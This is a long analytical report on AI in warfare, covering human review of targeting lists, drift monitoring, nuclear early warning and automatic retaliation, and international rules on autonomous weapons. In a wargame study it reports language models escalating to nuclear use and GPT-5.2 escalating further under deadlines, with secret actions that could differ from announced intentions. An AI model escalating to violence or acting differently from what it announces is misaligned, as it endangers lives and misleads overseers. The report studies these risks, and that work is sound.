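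If reviewers had enough time to catch the same share of errors as on the manual list, the AI list would lead to two wrongful strikes per 1,000 targets, half as many as the manual list. The better software is an advantage as long as the military does not use it only to process more targets.

Errors in a list can also be correlated. If many entries come from the same neglected database, many may be out of date at once, and an officer who checks a proposed target against that database won't catch the error. Some targeting experts want software to compare each target with public services such as Google Maps and send any discrepancy to a person. That would use AI to take targets off the list as well as put them on, and a false alarm would cause only a delay. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features and so don't get them.

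The benefits of striking more targets are also uncertain. In July Cooper reportedly told the White House and the Pentagon that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, yet Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers in November. Feldstein thinks leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory. If the thousandth target contributes little to winning, leaving it off the list to allow a proper check of the others would do little harm to the war effort.

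### Dividing a decision into parts

In *Machine Learning and Life-and-Death Decisions on the Battlefield* (2021), the American officers DeWees, Umphres and Tung propose a remedy that divides the choice of a target into four steps: listing the available options, defining the possible outcomes of each, estimating how likely those outcomes are, and deciding how much each outcome is worth. They would give the first three steps mainly to machines, because people are bad at estimating probabilities and worse at combining them. Only people would do the fourth, which means weighing military gain against lives.

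The computer would then combine the steps:

score of an option = sum of (chance of each outcome × value of that outcome)

The values have to be numbers. In the officers' example, a commander gives 1,000 points to destroying an enemy aircraft carrier and −500 to losing a fighter jet. Sinking one carrier without loss scores the same as sinking two carriers and losing two jets. If the commander strongly prefers one of these results, the points need adjusting. Using points has an advantage over intuition because it leaves a record of what the commander was willing to risk and for what.

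The weakness is that the human step depends on the machine's steps. For example, a commander might value destroying a naval building at 10 points, mistakenly striking a school at −10,000, and not attacking at zero.

| Machine's estimate of the chance that the building is a school | Score of attacking |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | About 9 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 0 |
| 1 in 20 | About −490 |

The commander's values are the same in every row. The machine might report the first estimate and recommend the attack if it has an old record that lists the building as naval, or report the third if it has the analyst's note. Leaving the moral judgement to people does not protect anyone if the facts behind it are false, so a person would also need to see how old the evidence is and be able to reject the estimate.

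Points also fit the law of war badly. Enough points for military gain could outweigh any number of civilian deaths, but the law forbids a direct attack on a school used only as a school, whatever the gain. Programmers would have to add such prohibitions as fixed limits. DeWees and colleagues also allow commanders to set the values in advance so that machines can act at full speed. The commander then assigns a value to a category of deaths before knowing who will die, and the dignity objection to weapons that target people applies again.

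*Synthesized Command & Control* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) argues that software left to position forces and rank targets may also narrow the options unacceptably before it requests approval. An officer offered three buildings to bomb may never learn that jamming a radar would have achieved the same end. The paper proposes building the commander's intentions into the software from the start. This could keep unwanted options off the list, but somebody would still have to foresee which intentions will matter.

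### Monitoring the system instead of each strike

The other remedy goes further by no longer having people approve each target. In an essay for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, Michael Santoro, a professor of management, imagines that soldiers have a report of a threat involving a white van. Any white van they see might carry a bomb or a family. Under stricter rules for attacking, soldiers would spare more families but miss more bombs, and no rule prevents both errors. Santoro argues that leaders should settle this balance when they design the system, because a tired operator under pressure will not apply it consistently. Operators would then watch for drift, a gradual change in the system's pattern of attacks, and intervene if they saw a system-wide problem.

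Santoro doubts that an operator who knows no more than the system can reliably correct it. This part of the argument fits Minab well, because an officer looking at the old record would have had no reason to object. Santoro also answers the common objection that combat is too varied for software. If a situation is too new for a model trained on extensive data, a single person with seconds to decide may do no better. But people can sometimes do what a model may not, such as telephone someone, ask for a new photograph or wait. The remedy is most convincing when they have no time for any of these.

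Monitoring for drift would probably not have prevented the strike on the school. One wrong building among 1,000 does not change the overall pattern, and the strike may not have looked unusual on a screen. Even a serious decline in accuracy can take hundreds of strikes to detect. If the share of wrongful strikes doubled from 1 to 2 per cent, monitors would need the results of about 900 strikes to have about a four-in-five chance of noticing, with less than a one-in-20 chance of a false alarm. At the pace of the first day, that many strikes would take less than 22 hours, and about 18 of them would be wrongful.

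The monitors would also have to know which strikes were wrongful. Lewis considers this crucial, and sees failing to check results afterwards as a greater risk than the choice between human and machine. A gun crew can see within seconds whether a missile is still flying, but establishing who was inside a bombed building can take weeks. The Pentagon's delay over Minab shows that an institution may also be slow to report findings that embarrass it. Drift monitoring is therefore much better suited to tasks with many similar decisions and quick, clear results, such as shooting down uncrewed drones over empty water, than to bombing buildings in a city.

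According to Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, monitors would also face the long, dull watches that wore down Patriot crews, and some displays hide uncertainty or make it hard to intervene. The essay proposes spreading human judgement over a weapon's whole life. Developers choose the training data, commanders set the area and permitted targets, and operators guide the weapon, observe it and stop it if necessary.

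Spreading judgement across more people also spreads responsibility. Santoro replies that military justice already distinguishes honest mistakes from negligence and intentional wrongdoing, and could apply the same distinctions to engineers and procurement officers. That is possible in principle, but at Minab it would mean finding out who left two databases unconnected, who reviewed the building without updating its record, and who chose a pace that left so little time for checking. An approval step at least identifies one person to start with. It would be more useful if the officer who signed also had to confirm the date of the latest image and a second source for what the building was, and if each day's list were limited to the number of targets officers could check this way.

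## Nuclear launch: false alarms and automatic retaliation

A nuclear warning centre faces a similar problem to a Patriot battery. Sensors show incoming missiles, and someone has a few minutes to decide whether they are real. The scope of an error is far larger, since a government that believes a false alarm could start a nuclear war. No government admits to leaving that decision entirely to a machine, but the Soviet Union built a system that partly automated it, and some strategists see advantages in automating more of it.

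### The false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren sounded at Serpukhov-15, a command centre near Moscow for the Soviet early-warning satellites. The satellites used infrared sensors to detect the heat of missile engines. According to the screens in front of the duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the United States had launched one missile, and soon afterwards four more. A missile from the American Midwest would take about half an hour to arrive.

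Petrov's orders were to pass the warning up the chain of command. Instead he reported a malfunction and waited for other evidence. Soviet ground radars would have picked up real missiles some minutes later, once the missiles rose above the horizon, but no missiles appeared. Investigators later concluded that a satellite had detected sunlight reflected from high clouds and that the software had misclassified the reflections as missile engines.

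Petrov doubted the alert partly because he understood that a real American attack would involve a huge number of missiles, not a handful, a point Kania (2018) emphasises in *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare*. He also knew that the satellite system was new, and he was suspicious of how quickly the alert had passed its 30 levels of checks. He later said he had never been certain that the alert was false. He thought it lucky that he, an engineer, was on duty, because his colleagues were career soldiers who had learned to follow orders. A general first praised him, but his superiors then reprimanded him for not keeping the log up to date, which is unlikely to have encouraged other officers to act as he did.

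Petrov reasoned that a real attack would involve many missiles, but this would not have exposed every false alarm. In November 1979, data simulating a full-scale Soviet attack got into the live computers of the American warning centre. A program that applied Petrov's reasoning would have rejected the 1983 alarm but accepted this one. The Americans found the mistake within minutes by checking with the radar and satellite sites, whose sensors had detected no missiles, and separate evidence also helped in 1983.

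### What else stood between the alarm and a launch

Petrov could not have launched missiles himself. If he had reported an attack, the warning would have gone to the General Staff, and only the country's leaders, then headed by Yuri Andropov, could have ordered a launch. Someone at each step could have asked whether radar had confirmed the attack. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations argued that no single person could have started or prevented a nuclear war, because neither country would act on data from only one system.

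That may describe the rules accurately, but it is little evidence of how well people would have followed them at one in the morning. Less than four weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and Soviet leaders feared a surprise American attack. A general who heard from the warning centre that missiles were coming might have read the next ambiguous signal as confirmation. Because Petrov reported a false alarm, the later safeguards were never needed.

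### Perimeter, the "Dead Hand"

Perimeter, often called the "Dead Hand" in the West, is a Soviet system for ordering nuclear retaliation after an attack has destroyed the normal chain of command. It is still in Russian service. The Soviet Union tested it in November 1984 and put it into service in early 1985, so it was not yet operating on the night of Petrov's alarm.

The main parts of Perimeter, the Soviet system for nuclear retaliation, are well documented. If an attack cut the usual communication links, rockets carrying radio transmitters instead of warheads would fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. The American researcher Bruce Blair described the system publicly in 1993, and the commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed in 2011 that it was still in service.

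People with inside knowledge disagree about whether a human gives Perimeter's launch order. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who worked on the system, said that the leadership had to activate it during a crisis, it had to lose contact with the General Staff, and its sensors had to detect signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, such as light, radiation and ground shock. If all three happened, he said, the decision passed to a few officers in a deep bunker, who could launch the command rockets. He also said that the Soviet Union had considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. But Varfolomei Korobushin, a former general in the missile forces, said in 1992 that the sensors could trigger a launch by themselves. Outsiders cannot check either account, and Russia may have changed the system since.

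If Yarynich was right, Perimeter would not have reacted to the sunlight on the clouds, because it responds to explosions, not warnings. For it to register an explosion that had not happened, several kinds of sensor would have to be wrong at once, which is much less likely than an error by one satellite. But detecting an explosion does not show who caused it. If a terrorist bomb or an accident with a Soviet warhead had destroyed the General Staff during a crisis, the readings might have looked like the start of an American attack.

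The officers in the bunker are formally in the loop, but they would be in a worse position than the Patriot crew that had no working radio link to its headquarters, because by design they would take over only when nobody was left to call. They could still hesitate, perhaps because there were too few explosions for a full attack, while a machine would need a rule for every such doubt to do the same.

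### How often is an alarm real?

Even an excellent sensor gives mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare enough, as with a Patriot battery when most aircraft overhead are friendly. Suppose that the chance of a nuclear attack in any year is 1 in 1,000, that the sensors catch 99 per cent of attacks, and that one serious false alarm occurs each year. These numbers are illustrative, and no one knows the true ones.

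chance that an alarm is real = expected real alarms ÷ (expected real alarms + expected false alarms)

This gives 0.00099 ÷ (0.00099 + 1), or about 0.1 per cent. There would be about 1,000 false alarms for each real one, and a machine that launched at every alarm would probably start a nuclear war at the first false one.

A second sensor greatly changes the result if it is independent of the first. Suppose that ground radars also catch 99 per cent of attacks and wrongly confirm only one in 1,000 of the satellites' false alarms. The table also includes a week of severe crisis, with a 1 in 100 chance of attack during that week and the usual rate of false alarms.

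| Situation | Satellite alarm only | Radar confirms the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary year | 0.1% | About 50% |
| A week of severe crisis | 34% | 99.8% |

The bottom right figure is the best argument for a simple rule, such as launching during a crisis if satellites and radars agree. But the argument holds only if the two sensors err independently. In 1979 the false data entered through the computers that combined the sensors' reports, so a rule written into those computers could have received false satellite and radar signals at once. An enemy or a third country might also fake both signals.

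The figure also depends on an estimate that the risk of attack that week is 1 in 100. That estimate is a judgement about a foreign government's intentions, which radar cannot measure. If the true risk were 1 in 10,000, the chance that a confirmed alarm was real would fall to about 84 per cent. False alarms may also become more frequent in a crisis, as both sides move their forces and their crews become more nervous.

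### Why scope outweighs simplicity

An engineer could write a launch rule in one line, and each condition might be as easy to measure as the speed of a missile approaching a ship. Even if this makes task complexity low, the expected harm depends on how much damage each error does.

Suppose that an automatic gun wrongly destroys an aircraft with two people on board once a year, and that an automatic nuclear launcher makes an error only once in 10,000 years but kills 100 million people each time. On average, the gun would cause two wrongful deaths a year and the launcher 10,000, even though the launcher errs far less often. Nobody could show in practice that the launcher was this reliable, because by the usual statistical rule, testers would need about 30,000 years of operation without an error to be 95 per cent confident that its error rate was that low.

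Nobody can call back a ballistic missile, and the other side may have launched its reply before the first government understands its mistake. Bombers, however, can take off on a warning and turn back if it proves false. A military could therefore let a machine order bombers into the air on much weaker evidence than it should require for firing a missile, although the enemy might mistake the take-off for an attack.

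A government also has to compare the cost of waiting with the cost of being wrong. Launching at once is better on average only if

chance the alarm is real × gain from launching now > chance it is false × harm of launching in error

If an alarm has a 0.1 per cent chance of being real, launching is justified only if the gain in a real attack would be about 1,000 times the harm in a false alarm. Launching early does not stop the warheads already in flight. It only lets a country use missiles that the attack might otherwise destroy, and perhaps hit some enemy weapons before they take off. This gain is small if enough weapons would survive the attack anyway, so the pressure a country feels to automate depends largely on the weapons it has hidden at sea.

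### The case for automatic retaliation

The best argument for automatic retaliation is that it could prevent the attack altogether. An enemy might hope to kill a country's leaders in the first few minutes, before they could order a counterattack. If the enemy knows that a machine will launch one regardless, killing the leaders would not prevent retaliation. A human successor might also reasonably decide that killing millions of people after the war is lost would achieve nothing. A machine would launch anyway, so the threat would be more believable.

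Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. Payne (2026) reports in *AI Arms and Influence* that the two had earlier found in survey experiments that threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less control over them. Such experiments measure how people respond to an imagined threat, not how a government behaves under a real one. Still, the logic is sound, and pointing out that machines make mistakes is not enough to rebut it.

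Another argument for automatic retaliation is that it gives leaders more time to decide. If they are confident that their country will retaliate even if they are killed, they do not have to act within minutes of a warning and can wait to see whether the missiles are real, as Petrov did. On this view, Perimeter was partly a safeguard against rash decisions in Moscow. This would also explain why the Soviet Union kept it secret, since a secret system cannot deter an enemy but can reassure the leaders who know about it.

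Automatic retaliation makes a nuclear threat credible because no one can cancel it, but for the same reason no one could stop a launch triggered by a sensor fault. The question is whether a state could guarantee retaliation in another way while keeping the power to cancel it.

### Other ways to guarantee a reply

Submarines are the most important alternative to automatic retaliation. They are very hard to find, so an attacker cannot expect to destroy them all. A country that has them can therefore absorb a strike before deciding whether to retaliate. Britain has kept at least one submarine armed with nuclear missiles on patrol at all times since 1969. Each of these submarines carries a handwritten letter from the prime minister, telling the commander what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The prime minister has made the decision in advance, but people on board must still establish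 that the government is gone, and they have far more than half an hour to do so.

Submarines are expensive, and radio reaches them poorly under water. Better sensors might one day make them easier to find. A country with one boat at sea also loses its guarantee of retaliation if that boat sinks.

Hardened communications help launch orders get through, and a military can automate this delivery without automating the decision to launch. From 1967 to 1991, the United States had its own rockets carrying transmitters, which could broadcast launch orders if an attack had destroyed the ground stations. They did much the same job as Perimeter's command rockets, but only people could give the order.

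Leaders can also delegate the decision to other people. Between 1961 and 1990 the United States always had an aircraft in the air with a general on board who could take command if headquarters on the ground were lost. Delegation makes it much harder to prevent retaliation by killing the president, but it also means more people might launch by mistake or without permission. Such authority should therefore apply only after confirmed explosions and the loss of higher command. Yarynich describes roughly the same conditions for Perimeter, but a general in an aircraft may have other contacts and more evidence than an officer in a sealed bunker.

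The simplest measure is to allow more time before launching. A government can adopt a policy of never launching on a warning alone, and it can store or configure its missiles so that they take hours to prepare. It would risk losing some missiles on the ground, and the policy might be hard to keep in a crisis. But if its submarines can guarantee retaliation, its land-based missiles don't need to launch before the first warhead lands.

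A state with few missiles, no quiet submarines and a single leader has the strongest reason to automate and the least money for good sensors. North Korea adopted a law in 2022 that orders a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangers its command system. This does not necessarily mean that a machine would launch the strike, since an officer with standing orders could do it.

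### Warning, planning, vetoing and firing

"AI in nuclear command" can mean very different things, with different errors.

| Role | What the machine does | What its error could cause |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Detects launches and assesses whether they are real | Leaders believe in an attack that is not happening, or miss a real one |
| Planning | Drafts and ranks possible responses | Leaders do not consider a better response, such as waiting |
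| Veto | Can block a launch that people have ordered | The country fails to reply to a real attack |
| Launch | Can fire without a human order | A nuclear war that nobody chose |

Agahi (2026) notes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that American early-warning systems are already semi-automated and that AI could improve how they process and verify information and present it to people. Software that recognised the angle of the sun on a satellite's lens, or noticed that the radars had detected nothing, would have helped Petrov. But Kania warns that automation bias may make officers less willing than he was to doubt a warning, and recommends checking each warning against the facts by several separate methods.

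Planning software could influence a decision without making it. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, expect governments to soon use such tools to help decide whether to go to war. They worry less about machines escaping control than about leaders who mistake fluent text for careful judgement and hand over responsibility. The false report about a Chinese ship in 2026 shows how such text can reach people who are ready to act. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) similarly argues that the effects of military AI depend more on organisations than on what any one model can do. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, return to their 2024 argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings opportunities as well as risks. One opportunity would be a planning tool that always listed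 "wait for the radars" among the options.

A hypothetical example with invented error rates illustrates the difference between a veto and a trigger. When an alarm is false, a person would wrongly launch 1 time in 1,000 and a machine 1 time in 100. When an attack is real, each would fail to reply 1 time in 100. The example assumes that their errors are independent.

| Arrangement | Wrongful launch at a false alarm | No reply to a real attack |
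|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Both must agree, so the machine can veto | 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 50 |
| Either can launch, so the machine can fire | About 1 in 91 | 1 in 10,000 |

Giving the machine a veto makes a wrongful launch 100 times less likely, while letting it launch on its own makes one 11 times more likely. The veto's benefit shrinks if the person and the machine look at the same faulty data. A veto also doubles the chance of no reply to a real attack, and an enemy would try hard to trigger it. But a government whose submarines survive can still reply an hour later, whereas it cannot undo a wrongful launch. Of these two powers, a government could therefore reasonably consider giving a machine only the veto, preferably with a slow procedure by which several people could override it.

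### Language models in nuclear wargames

Researchers have begun to test how large language models, the technology behind chatbots, behave in simulated nuclear crises. These tests are much more relevant to planning than to warning, because the researchers tell the models what is happening and ask how to respond.

Payne, of King's College London, had three models play the leaders of two fictional superpowers loosely based on the Cold War. They played 21 games with a total of 329 turns. On each turn both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5 to 15 per cent risk of an accident that made the action more severe than the one the model had chosen, and the opponent could not tell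 it was accidental.

At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Threats of a strategic strike on the enemy's homeland occurred in 76 per cent.

| Model | Games with tactical nuclear use | Games reaching strategic threats | Games reaching all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

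The last column covers only three cases. Gemini chose all-out war once. In GPT-5.2's two cases, the accident rule raised an already extreme choice to the maximum. No model chose any of the eight concession options, even when losing. Threats usually failed, as opponents backed down after only 25 per cent of nuclear-level actions.

The most useful finding for the design of safeguards is that GPT-5.2 escalated further in games with a deadline. In games without one, it was restrained and lost every time to the other models. In games with a fixed last turn, its typical highest action rose from nuclear posturing to roughly the level of a strategic nuclear threat, and it won 75 per cent of them. A test without time pressure would have made it look far safer than it was. This is worrying because officials might consult such a tool with only half an hour to decide. However, the games with deadlines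 also used different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the two effects.

The 95 per cent figure should be treated with more caution. The game rewarded escalation, because its rules gave territory to the side that acted more forcefully, and a side that gained enough territory won. One leader's profile included a high tolerance of risk. No people played the same games for comparison, and newer models have since replaced all three. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and says that nobody is proposing to let such models make nuclear decisions.

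A much larger study found far less nuclear use. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, varied the country the model was advising, and asked every question five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, the models could choose not to escalate, or to threaten or use conventional or nuclear force. Every model chose to use nuclear force in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. They chose nuclear threats more often, in 8 to 22 per cent of answers depending on the model.

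The gap between the studies arises partly because they count different things. Payne's games averaged about 31 choices, counting both sides. If each choice independently had a 2 per cent chance of being nuclear use, about 47 per cent of such games would include it. The rest of the gap probably comes from the rules, the models and the pressure of a long contest in which each side reacts to the other.

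The models in the larger study were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and for 24 per cent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, given the same facts. Consistency is not enough, however, since the most consistent model, Gemini, also chose nuclear use most often. The models chose nuclear options more often when advising North Korea (31 per cent of answers) than when advising the United States (10 per cent), which may partly reflect real differences in policy.

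This study's weaknesses are the opposite of Payne's. Its single multiple-choice question leaves out negotiation and the other side's reaction. The options also did not include asking for more information, which is essentially how Petrov handled his alarm. Jensen and colleagues had no answers from human experts to compare with the models' answers. They cite an earlier experiment, without nuclear options, in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts, and another in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. A tool whose advice can change with the language used, or when a question is repeated, is unfit to fire a weapon. Officials could still use it to look for options they had missed, if they never treated its first answer as a recommendation.

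### What governments have promised

In November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the two countries' first such joint statement. The political declaration included no inspections or penalties, and it covered the decision to launch but not the software that might shape that decision.

Two years later, governments still support the principle but have not made it binding. By Jensen and colleagues' count, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. The other two are North Korea and Israel, which does not officially acknowledge having nuclear weapons. Perry World House observed in November 2026 that governments find it fairly easy to disavow a machine that launches nuclear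 weapons by itself, but have not formally committed to renouncing one.

President Donald Trump and Xi have since reached a broader and vaguer understanding. They agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported. After they met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said both sides accepted that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). His account refers to major military operations in general and does not mention nuclear weapons or the 2024 statement. "Involved" is also weaker than "in control". Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

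The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the principle into practical safeguards. States could, for example, promise to keep planning software physically separate from launch systems, and to require two independent kinds of sensor to detect an attack before anyone calls it confirmed. A rival could not easily verify either promise without seeing some of a country's most secret equipment. But a state would have its own reasons to keep both promises, because believing a false alarm would put it in as much danger as the country it blamed.

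The wider setting for nuclear arms control is poor. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and a conference to review the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended that May without agreement. Perry World House nevertheless considers AI one of the more promising subjects for new nuclear agreements. It argues that militaries adopt technology slowly enough for rules made now to remain relevant for years, even if AI models change every few months.

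## Rules that limit delegation by target, place and time

The promises about nuclear launch concern a single decision. Armed forces make too many other kinds of lethal decision for anyone to write a separate rule for each, so most rules on autonomous weapons limit what a weapon may attack, where, and for how long. These limits apply the three criteria before anyone knows the circumstances of a particular attack. The United States has had such a policy since 2012. The ICRC proposed stricter limits in 2021, and states have been negotiating international limits in Geneva.

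### The American directive

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) sets American policy. It requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* had made the same point about the 2012 version. As the main safeguard, three of the Pentagon's highest officials must review and approve a weapon before formal development and again before it enters service.

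Four groups of weapons need no senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.
- Autonomous weapons that defend a base, or a ship or vehicle with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks. An operator must be able to stop them, and they may target only equipment.
- Autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, under the same two conditions.
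- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment.

The table applies these rules to some of the earlier cases, as if each were a new American system.

| System | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx on a crewed ship | No | It defends the ship, and an operator can stop it |
| Patriot in automatic mode at a base | No | It defends the base, and an operator can stop it |
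| Harpy | Yes | It searches for radars to attack, with no operator choosing among them |
| Border gun that fires automatically | Yes | Its targets are people |
| Maven | No | It proposes targets, and officers choose them |
| Landmine | No | The directive does not apply to mines |

The exemptions follow task complexity fairly well, because they cover weapons that attack equipment or that leave the choice of target to a person. They depend much less on the environment. Patriot would be exempt in the crowded sky of 2003 just as it would be over an empty desert, since a piloted aircraft presumably counts as equipment. The directive does require realistic testing against an enemy who adapts, and more testing if the surroundings change, but moving an exempt weapon to a busier place would not by itself require the senior officials to review it.

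The directive requires a weapon to complete its attacks within a time and area "consistent with commander and operator intentions", or else to stop or ask an operator. It gives no figures for either, so the commander decides the limits. A drone could comply with the rule whether the commander intended it to search for three minutes or nine hours.

The 2023 revision also dropped a clause on weapons that lose contact. The 2012 version from the U.S. Department of Defense barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles from choosing new targets by themselves after losing contact. A drone designed to start choosing its own targets when the enemy jams its link would no longer count as semi-autonomous, so it would usually need review by senior officials, who could now approve it.

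Another change exempted weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that this made it easier to develop a lethal robot dog, as long as it shoots at equipment and not at people.

Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, criticised the revision for leaving key terms ambiguous and for keeping a waiver that lets the deputy defence secretary set aside the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". It also quotes a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019, seven years after the review was introduced, that no weapon had yet had to undergo it. The exemptions may have been too broad, or the prospect of a review may have discouraged people from proposing weapons that would need one.

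The 2023 version can remain valid for up to ten years, and ARI still treated it as current policy in 2026. The dispute that year was mainly about its definitions, which Tan argued in July need an update but not an overhaul. The distinction between a "specific target group" and a class of targets is particularly important. A weapon that picks among the tanks in a particular formation is semi-autonomous because the formation is a specific group, whereas a weapon that attacks any tank of a certain model is autonomous because the model is a class.

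The drone that hit Zaporizhzhia would be hard to classify. If the objects at one gas station count as a specific group, the drone would be semi-autonomous and an American equivalent would need no senior review, even though the drone's software was to make the final choice in the middle of a city.

### What the ICRC proposed in 2021

In May 2021 the ICRC recommended new binding rules that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that target people. It proposed a combination of limits for the rest. The weapons should attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. States should limit the duration, area and scale of each weapon's use, and use it only where no civilians are present. People should supervise the weapons and be able to intervene and switch them off in time.

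Each proposal addresses at least one criterion. Limiting targets to objects that are military by nature keeps the task simple, because the status of such objects rarely changes. Limits on area, duration and the presence of civilians keep the environment manageable. A limit on scale reduces the spread of errors, and the ability to switch a weapon off makes them more reversible. The ban on unpredictable weapons covers cases where nobody could estimate the error rate.

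The ban on targeting people partly reflects task complexity, but it also has a moral basis, so it is stricter than the criteria alone require.

### The Geneva text

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that restricts landmines and blinding lasers. Its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) worked on a draft for three years. In 2023 the group had already concluded that states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*. The group's *Rolling text*, dated 18 December 2025, set out these limits in more detail.

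| Limit | ICRC, 2021 | Geneva draft, December 2025 | American directive | Main criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable weapons | Ban | No use if the user cannot anticipate and limit the effects as the law requires | Testing, and senior review for some weapons | Task complexity and environment |
| Targets | No people, only objects military by nature | Limited types, restricted to "military objects" | People allowed, but only after senior review | Task complexity |
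| Area | Limited | A defined perimeter | Whatever area the commander intends | Environment |
| Duration | Limited | Limited | Whatever time the commander intends | Environment |
| Scale | Limited | Limited number of attacks without human action | No specific limit | Spread |
| Stopping the weapon | Supervision and timely deactivation | Timely deactivation, self-destruction or both | Operators can stop a supervised weapon before "unacceptable levels of damage" | Reversibility |

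The Geneva draft resembles the ICRC's list but is weaker. Most of its limits are only things that states "should" do. Its prohibitions largely repeat existing law, since a weapon that nobody can use lawfully is already illegal. It does not explicitly ban targeting people, and its term "military objects" could include a hotel that troops are using. In August 2026 the ICRC (2026) urged the group to keep everything in the draft and add rules on both points.

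The group adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, a transcript of a meeting the following week, the chair called the report a "monumental result". Austria, however, said that a few delegations had insisted on late changes and that important paragraphs had been deleted. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) agreed that the report did not reflect all the progress made, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

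According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate said that the text created no new legal obligations, did not require constant human control of a weapon, and should not become the basis for a binding treaty. States had agreed on the wording but disagreed about its purpose.

The report defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as one "capable of" identifying, selecting and attacking a target without intervention by its operator. The American directive bases its definition on how the designers intended the weapon to function. The difference would matter for a drone sold for use with a person in the loop but whose software could also search for targets alone. Under the Geneva definition, the capability is enough, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to avoid the rules by describing the product differently.

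But the definition may be too broad. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL:Talk!, 2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari points out that the group dropped a requirement that a system's parts be "functionally integrated", so the parts now only have to operate together. In a network where any sensor may pass a target to any weapon, a distant radar might count as part of an autonomous weapon because it could contribute to an attack. States might then have to review the radar's legality as they would a weapon's. Sari doubts that states clearly intended this.

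### What the limits leave to commanders

These rules deal best with the environment, because area and duration are easy to specify before launch and together determine how much a weapon will encounter.

But none of the three texts sets a numerical limit. A duty to limit duration leaves open whether nine hours is too long, and a commander under pressure may choose the longest period that the weapon's fuel allows. States can agree on figures, as they did in the 1996 rules on landmines. A single time limit would suit autonomous weapons badly, because an hour over the open ocean may be safer than a minute over a town, but a rule could set different limits for different kinds of place. Deveraux's checklist would involve higher headquarters in some of these choices, but that too depends on the military's own judgement.

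The rules account for only part of task complexity. Limiting targets to tanks and warships makes identification easier, but commanders must still weigh the likely harm to bystanders before launch.

The rules capture scope of impact least well of the criteria. A limit on the number of attacks would help if it covered the whole operation. If the limit were one attack per drone, an army that launched 500 drones with the same fault could still carry out 500 wrongful attacks. The Geneva draft refers to the scale of "the operation", which could include the whole swarm, but it does not mention shared faults. None of the texts sets a limit based on escalation, so an accurate strike during a crisis could comply with every limit on target, place and time and still start a war.

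### What states agreed in November 2026

On 21 November 2026 the convention's review conference agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). States did not decide whether the accord would be legally binding. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had unsuccessfully proposed starting formal negotiations on a set of rules.

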